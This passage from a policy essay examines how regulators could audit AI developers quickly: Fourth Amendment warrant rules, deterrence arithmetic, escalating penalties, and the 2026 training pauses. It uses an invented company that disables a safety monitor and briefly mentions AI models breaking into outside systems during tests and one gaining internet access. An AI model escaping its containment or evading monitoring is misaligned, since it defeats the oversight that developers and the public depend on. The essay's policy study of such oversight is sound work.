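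The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company told customers it was honouring the accord when it wasn't, the FTC or a state could treat the statement as deceptive. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they advertise, but also a reason to describe their controls vaguely.

Congress could create a real power to inspect developers, but the FRONTIER Act remains a bill, and no comprehensive federal AI law had passed by mid-November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that a comprehensive bill was before Congress with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some legislators want developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

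An audit of a model's security might not reveal that Larkfield had switched off a monitor. To deal with cases like this one, a federal law would need to cover the company's conduct and allow audits outside the normal schedule.

### Can American inspectors arrive unannounced?

American inspectors can arrive at a business without warning, but they usually need a warrant to enter if the owner objects. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to commercial buildings as well as homes.

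The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), in which the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the law allowing OSHA, the workplace safety agency, to inspect without a warrant was unconstitutional. In 1975, an OSHA inspector asked to look around the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business, but it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, and the inspector didn't have one.

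The ruling restricted inspections less than this suggests. OSHA doesn't have to show the kind of probable cause that police need in a criminal case. A judge can approve a visit because of specific evidence of a violation, or because the agency chose the workplace under a neutral plan, such as one based on the industry's accident record. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the business, so the visit can still be a surprise. Justice Stevens objected in his dissent that a warrant this easy to get was little more than a formality. The majority expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant.

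*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is more relevant to an AI developer because it concerned inspections of records rather than premises. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot and jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the requirement to show records on demand, by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it.

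The city could still require hotels to keep the records. The Court said officers could issue a simple administrative subpoena themselves, and that an owner who wanted a review would then have to object. An officer who suspected that someone would alter the register before the hearing could guard it until then. A regulator could do much the same with an AI developer's logs by blocking deletions while a judge considers the company's objection.

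"Closely regulated" industries are an exception, and inspectors may need no warrant there. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Lower courts have added others, such as trucking. Even in these industries, the law has to limit when inspectors come and what they may examine, as a partial substitute for a warrant.

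A government could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list because it poses a serious danger to the public, a factor the Court considered in *Patel*. But developers need no licence, and the first state laws aimed at them are very new. A legislature that relied on this exception would risk having a court throw out its first important case. Getting a warrant takes perhaps a day if the evidence is ready, so avoiding one would save little time.

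### What a statute for AI developers would need

The constitutional rules allow for a 30-day audit if a judge is involved from the start. The law should specify which judges can approve an audit and what evidence they need. In Larkfield's case, the engineer could sign a sworn statement naming the team, the model and the eleven dates, which would be far more specific than any evidence OSHA had about Barlow. For visits without a tip, the regulator could choose companies and teams at random under a published plan.

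A warrant to enter Larkfield's offices wouldn't be enough, because inspectors couldn't examine locked laptops. The law should therefore require the company to supply working accounts and someone who can use the systems. The warrant should list the records it covers, such as the monitor's settings, their history and the team's computing records. A precise list would also make the warrant harder to challenge.

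The company should have to preserve its records even while it objects to the audit, because keeping a copy of its own logs reveals no secrets. Larkfield would have, for example, two working days to argue that a particular document was irrelevant or too sensitive. The judge could hear the argument in private while the auditor worked on everything else. If Larkfield appealed, the disputed documents could stay sealed while the rest of the audit continued.

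Questioning staff is harder than obtaining records. Larkfield can't withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate the company, because only individuals have the right against self-incrimination. The manager who approved the exemption can therefore refuse to answer if a truthful answer might expose her to prosecution. The regulator should be able to call witnesses within a week and should let them bring their own lawyers, since a lawyer paid by Larkfield might want the engineer to say little.

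Under *Patel*, a company must be able to ask for a review before it is punished for refusing a demand for records. The reserved penalty should therefore start on the day Larkfield disobeys the judge's order. Waiting for the order adds a few days, but it removes the company's best excuse, because a neutral judge will already have heard and rejected its objections.

A private auditor sent by the state would probably need the same warrant, because courts can treat private people who search on the government's behalf as its agents. A company can still agree to inspections by contract, as Anthropic has with METR, and most developers might rather cooperate than have a judge read their engineer's complaint.

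A state could pass most of this on its own, but its warrants would be valid only within its borders. California inspectors could enter an office in San Francisco and order a company there to produce logs from a data centre in another state. If the team that switched off the monitor worked in Seattle, they would need Washington State's help to enter the building. A federal law would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't let American inspectors into a laboratory in London.

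## Which penalties would make a developer comply quickly?

A developer has a strong reason to comply quickly if each day of delay costs it more than it gains. Most fines don't create this incentive, because they arrive months or years later and don't grow in the meantime. A temporary ban on selling or running a model harms the company from the first day, and the company can end it by complying. But a mistaken ban does more damage than a mistaken fine, because a court can't restore lost time the way it can refund money.

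### When breaking a rule pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, analysed law enforcement as an economic problem. The simplest version of the theory is that a company will obey a rule if

p × F > g

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, F is the penalty, and g is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, gained $2 million by running a model for eleven days with its monitor off. Part of the gain would be savings on computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models. If Larkfield's team used $5 million of computing power in those eleven days, the monitor would have cost about $1 million. The other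 $1 million is the value of finishing the experiments sooner.

If the regulator were certain to catch Larkfield, any penalty above $2 million would be enough. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, and with a 1% chance it has to exceed $200 million.

California's frontier AI law allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Even if a court counted each of the eleven days as a separate violation, a 10% chance of an $11 million penalty is an expected penalty of only $1.1 million, so breaking the rule would still be profitable. If tips from employees raised the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty would be $5.5 million, and the existing maximum would be high enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

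A low maximum fine can also make it cheaper not to investigate. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). At that cost, a company that faced only a single $1 million fine for failing to investigate would save money by paying it.

Economists usually base the ideal fine on the harm rather than the offender's gain. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that if punishment is certain, the fine should equal the harm, so that a company breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose. It also shows that fines deter too little when the harm exceeds the offender's wealth. This is a problem for frontier AI. If Larkfield's unmonitored model had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm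 would be $1 billion. For the expected fine to match that with a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $10 billion, which could bankrupt the company.

Stalling an audit is easier to deter, because the regulator always knows when a company has refused a request. The penalty only has to exceed what the company gains by refusing. If Larkfield's logs would expose it to a $20 million fine, the penalty for withholding them must exceed $20 million.

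For comparison, the EU's daily penalty for obstructing an investigation of an AI system can reach 5% of average daily turnover. If Larkfield has a turnover of $10 billion a year, that is up to about $1.4 million a day, and the total would not pass $20 million until the fifteenth day, halfway through a 30-day audit. A rapid audit therefore needs a higher daily rate or a different kind of penalty.

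Real companies don't calculate this precisely, and managers may not know their chances of being caught. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay on a 2016 review of corporate crime studies, finds the review's conclusions credible despite the limits of the data. In the review, frequent inspections seemed particularly important, and a mix of penalties and remedies also reduced offending.

### The enforcement pyramid

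*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of how to combine penalties, which arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. In their example, the regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade the company. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, temporarily closes the plant or suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes the licence permanently. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should stay near the base, because the company can see what will happen if it resists.

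A severe penalty therefore makes milder ones work, but it can't replace them. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. The public wouldn't accept this except after an extraordinary offence, and the station knows it, so the regulator's threats have little effect.

The pyramid also discourages stalling. A company may resist a rule it could afford to follow, because delay postpones the expense and may win it a cheaper deal. If the penalty rises with each refusal, waiting stops being profitable. Weapons inspectors and labour panels have lost months to delays that had few consequences for the other side.

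The evidence for the theory is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group of agencies that rarely or never used their huge powers, such as the power to take over banks. This fits the idea that a regulator with severe penalties available can get companies to comply through persuasion. But it could also mean that these agencies had grown too friendly with the companies they regulated.

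The main criticism of escalating penalties one step at a time is that it is dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) points out that a regulator may then have to start near the top of the scale. If a developer's agents were breaking into hospitals, for example, a warning letter would be clearly inadequate. The regulator would need to stop the agents before discussing the company's attitude.

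Baldwin and Black also report the objection that the pyramid can lead regulators to punish the wrong companies. A developer that causes widespread damage but cooperates might get a warning, while one that files a document late without causing harm but argues about it faces a heavy fine.

To address both objections, the regulator should base its first step on the danger and use the company's cooperation only to decide whether to increase or reduce the pressure afterward. It should also penalize the violation separately from any obstruction of the audit, so that cooperation doesn't cancel the penalty for a serious offence.

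AI developers are not licensed, so a regulator cannot revoke a licence, the penalty at the top of the enforcement pyramid. The most severe penalty would have to be a ban on sales or a halt to training.

### Seven penalties compared

The table assumes a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year. Apart from the legal maximums, the entries are estimates.

| Penalty | Size | Speed | Can the authorities undo it? |
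|---|---|---|---|
| Fine per violation | $1 million each in California, or 0.01% of revenue | Months to years | Yes, with a refund |
| Fine based on turnover | Up to $300 million in the EU | Four months or more | Yes, with a refund |
| Publicity | Depends on customers and staff | One day | Barely; a correction gets less attention |
| Hold on a release | Lost sales of the new model, and part of the company's lead | Days | They can lift it at once, but not restore the lead |
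| Halt to a training run | Idle chips and a later model | Hours | The run can resume from a saved copy, but the time is lost |
| Loss of government contracts | From nothing to a large share of revenue | Weeks to months | Only if no rival has taken over the work |
| Restricted computing power | Potentially all training and sales | Days, if the company rents its chips | Yes, but customers may have left |

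A hold on the next release is probably the best overall penalty for making a developer hand over records. It hurts the company without taking a product away from people who already rely on it. But it works only if a release is coming up, so a developer that launched a model last week could ignore the threat for months.

Losing government contracts is a poor penalty for stalling. It does nothing to a developer without such contracts, and it punishes the agency that has to replace the software. Officials could too easily use the penalty against a company they disliked for other reasons.

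Restricting computing power is the most drastic option. If a cloud company cut off all of a developer's chips, every business that used the developer's models would lose access to them. A regulator could limit the order to the chips the developer uses for research, but would need the developer's own records to identify them. A restriction would also be hard to enforce against a developer such as Google that owns many of its data centres.

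In Larkfield's case, the regulator should first order the company to stop running the unreleased model until the monitor is on. This targets the violation directly and has little effect on an innocent company, whose monitor would already be on. If Larkfield then withheld its logs, the regulator could also delay its next release.

### How many days of sales equal a fine?

The EU's maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of annual turnover, which equals about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size. A worldwide sales ban that lasted longer than that would cost the company more in lost revenue than the fine.

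No single government can ban sales worldwide. If a market brings in a share s of the company's revenue, the ban there has to last

(365 × 0.03) ÷ s days

to cost as much as the fine. In a market that brings in 20% of revenue, this is 10.95 ÷ 0.2, or about 55 days. A ban on one model that accounts for half of the company's sales in that market would take about 110 days.

These figures overstate how much a ban reduces profit, because a company needs less computing power when it isn't serving customers. If the company saves 40 cents for every dollar of lost sales, the worldwide ban has to last about 18 days to match the fine, and the ban in the smaller market about 91 days.

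Compared with the fine, the ban is worse than it appears from the figures. Some customers will switch to a rival and never return. The EU also bases its fine on revenue from the previous financial year, so a company whose revenue has since doubled pays only about five and a half days of current revenue.

For a rapid audit, when a penalty takes effect matters more than its total size. In the Larkfield timeline for Brussels, the fine arrives on day 164, and a company that has already decided to risk it saves nothing by handing over its logs on day 10 instead of day 30. Under a sales ban, the company would lose money on each of those 20 days.

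Companies also respond to pressures other than lost revenue. ChatGPT returned to Italy 29 days after the data protection authority's order. If Italy brought in 2% of OpenAI's revenue, which is a guess, the interruption would have cost the company just over half a day's worldwide revenue. Yet OpenAI made most of the required changes within the month, perhaps because it feared that other European countries would copy the order.

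### What a press release can do

Publicity is the cheapest penalty to impose and can be the fastest. The best evidence is Johnson's study of OSHA's press releases. The cutoff for issuing one was a fine of $40,000 to $45,000, depending on the region. Companies fined just above the cutoff were otherwise much like those fined just below it, so he could compare what happened around each group.

After a press release about one workplace's punishment, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. An OSHA inspection typically reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Publicity about a neighbour's punishment thus seems to have improved a workplace's compliance more than an inspection of its own would have.

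But the press releases led to improvement only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity gives workers an argument for demanding safer conditions and a union gives them the power to insist.

This result suggests that publicity alone may not work on AI laboratories, because they have no strong unions. Their researchers do have some bargaining power, since they are hard to replace and rivals would gladly hire them. Business customers could also react badly to a finding that a developer had ignored its own safety rules. But companies such as OpenAI already get so much attention that one more critical announcement would add little, and far less than it would for a small firm in Ohio.

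A regulator should publish its findings, since publishing costs almost nothing and lets other developers see what the regulator punishes. It should be more careful about announcing an accusation, because a company cleared three weeks later may never fully recover its reputation.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work and later resumed most of it. This counts against the argument developers might make that nobody can halt work on a frontier model without wrecking it.

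Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

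OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, it suspended cyber evaluations of unreleased models and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an April freeze on all changes to its main training environments, which lasted about a month. The company found problems in more than 10% of these environments and fixed them before using those environments again. In February, it had discarded three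 days of training on one model and restarted from an earlier saved copy.

These cases are good evidence that holds are feasible. A company can stop one kind of training while its products stay on sale, and it can return to a saved copy of a model instead of starting over. It can also stop quickly. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting suspicious activity, and should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A company could pause work the same way when a regulator orders it to.

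The holds were expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no total. Such losses make a hold useful as a penalty, because a hold that did a developer no harm wouldn't persuade it to hand over records.

All of these pauses were voluntary, however, and the companies chose what to stop, when to stop it and when their fixes were good enough to start again. A company ordered to pause would have a reason to interpret the order as narrowly as possible, for example by renaming a training run or moving it to another cluster. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks outsiders may not have known whether the pause had ended. A regulator would need access to computing records to check that a run had stopped, and the order would have to state what the company must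 do before restarting it.

A compulsory hold on a release has less of a track record. The closest American example is the White House's informal request to Anthropic over Mythos.

### Mistakes, silence and rivals

A regulator in a hurry will sometimes penalise a company that did nothing wrong. This is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because obeying the rule no longer protects the company. If e is the chance that an innocent company gets the same penalty by mistake, the condition becomes

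(p − e) × F > g

If a violator has a 10% chance of being caught, a $20 million fine cancels Larkfield's $2 million gain. If an innocent company also has a 2% chance of being punished, the fine must rise to $25 million, because Larkfield could be fined even if it complied. Raising fines to make up for careless investigations would also increase the amount an innocent company pays when it is wrongly punished.

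The best protection is to use early evidence only for narrow, short measures. A regulator could stop one model for a week based on an engineer's sworn statement, but should need a full investigation before imposing a large fine. The hold should expire automatically unless a judge extends it. If the hold proves baseless, the government should compensate the company, which would also make officials more careful.

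Fast penalties also raise due process concerns. Under EU rules, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, but a company has no right to see the file until it receives preliminary findings. A developer could therefore have to take a model off the market without having seen all the evidence against it. A short delay for a hearing would solve most of this problem. The regulator could give the company a summary of the evidence with the order and let it argue its case before a judge within two or three days. Fines are not urgent, so they can wait for the full procedure.

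Companies might also respond to tougher penalties by reporting less. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that inspectors who behave like tough law enforcers get little information, while friendly ones often get tips from managers. This matters more at an AI developer than at a factory because so much of the evidence is invisible from outside. A company could even avoid looking for violations.

A discount for companies that report their own violations would help. Suppose the fine for Larkfield's violation is $25 million and the chance of detection is 10%, so the expected fine is $2.5 million. If Larkfield would pay only $2.3 million by reporting itself, reporting is cheaper than risking detection. The reduced fine is still more than the $2 million Larkfield gained from the violation, so it would lose money by breaking the rule and then confessing. The discount has to be more than 90% in this case,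 which voters may not like. It also gives a company that never checks its logs no reason to start, so the law needs a separate duty to look for violations, with its own penalty.

A developer under a hold loses ground to competitors, some of which may be less careful. Anthropic distinguishes between one company slowing down for safety and a whole industry doing so, and argues that the second requires coordination to prevent a race to the bottom. A hold during an audit is meant to be painful, but it should harm a cooperative company as little as possible. The regulator should therefore lift it once the company has corrected any immediate danger and handed over its records, even if the auditors need three more weeks to read them.

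A government worried about Chinese competition will prefer a sales ban to a halt on training. A sales ban can apply to any company that wants to sell in the country, so it doesn't favour foreign developers, whereas a halt on training affects only companies within the government's reach. But a sales ban does nothing about a model like Larkfield's that exists only inside the company.

The most difficult objection is that governments won't penalise a company they consider vital to the economy or national security. Baldwin and Black note that some penalties are too severe to be a credible threat, and that regulators may hold back for fear of the political consequences. Shutting down a country's leading AI developer is surely one of those penalties, so a threat to delay its next model by a week would be more credible.

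A legislature could also make penalties automatic, so that officials don't decide whether to impose them. Baldwin and Black mention an American banking law that prescribes what the regulator should do when a bank's capital falls to certain levels. An AI law could similarly require a hold on a developer's next release if it hasn't handed over the requested records after, say, five days. Ayres and Braithwaite compare penalties of this kind to an army that burns the bridges behind it, so that its enemy knows it can't retreat. Automatic penalties make it harder to be lenient when a company has a good excuse, so a judge should be able to suspend them.

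Even then, a government could change the law or grant an exemption. The Mythos request suggests that officials will restrain a leading developer when they fear what its model can do. They may be much less willing to restrain one for handing over its logs five days late.
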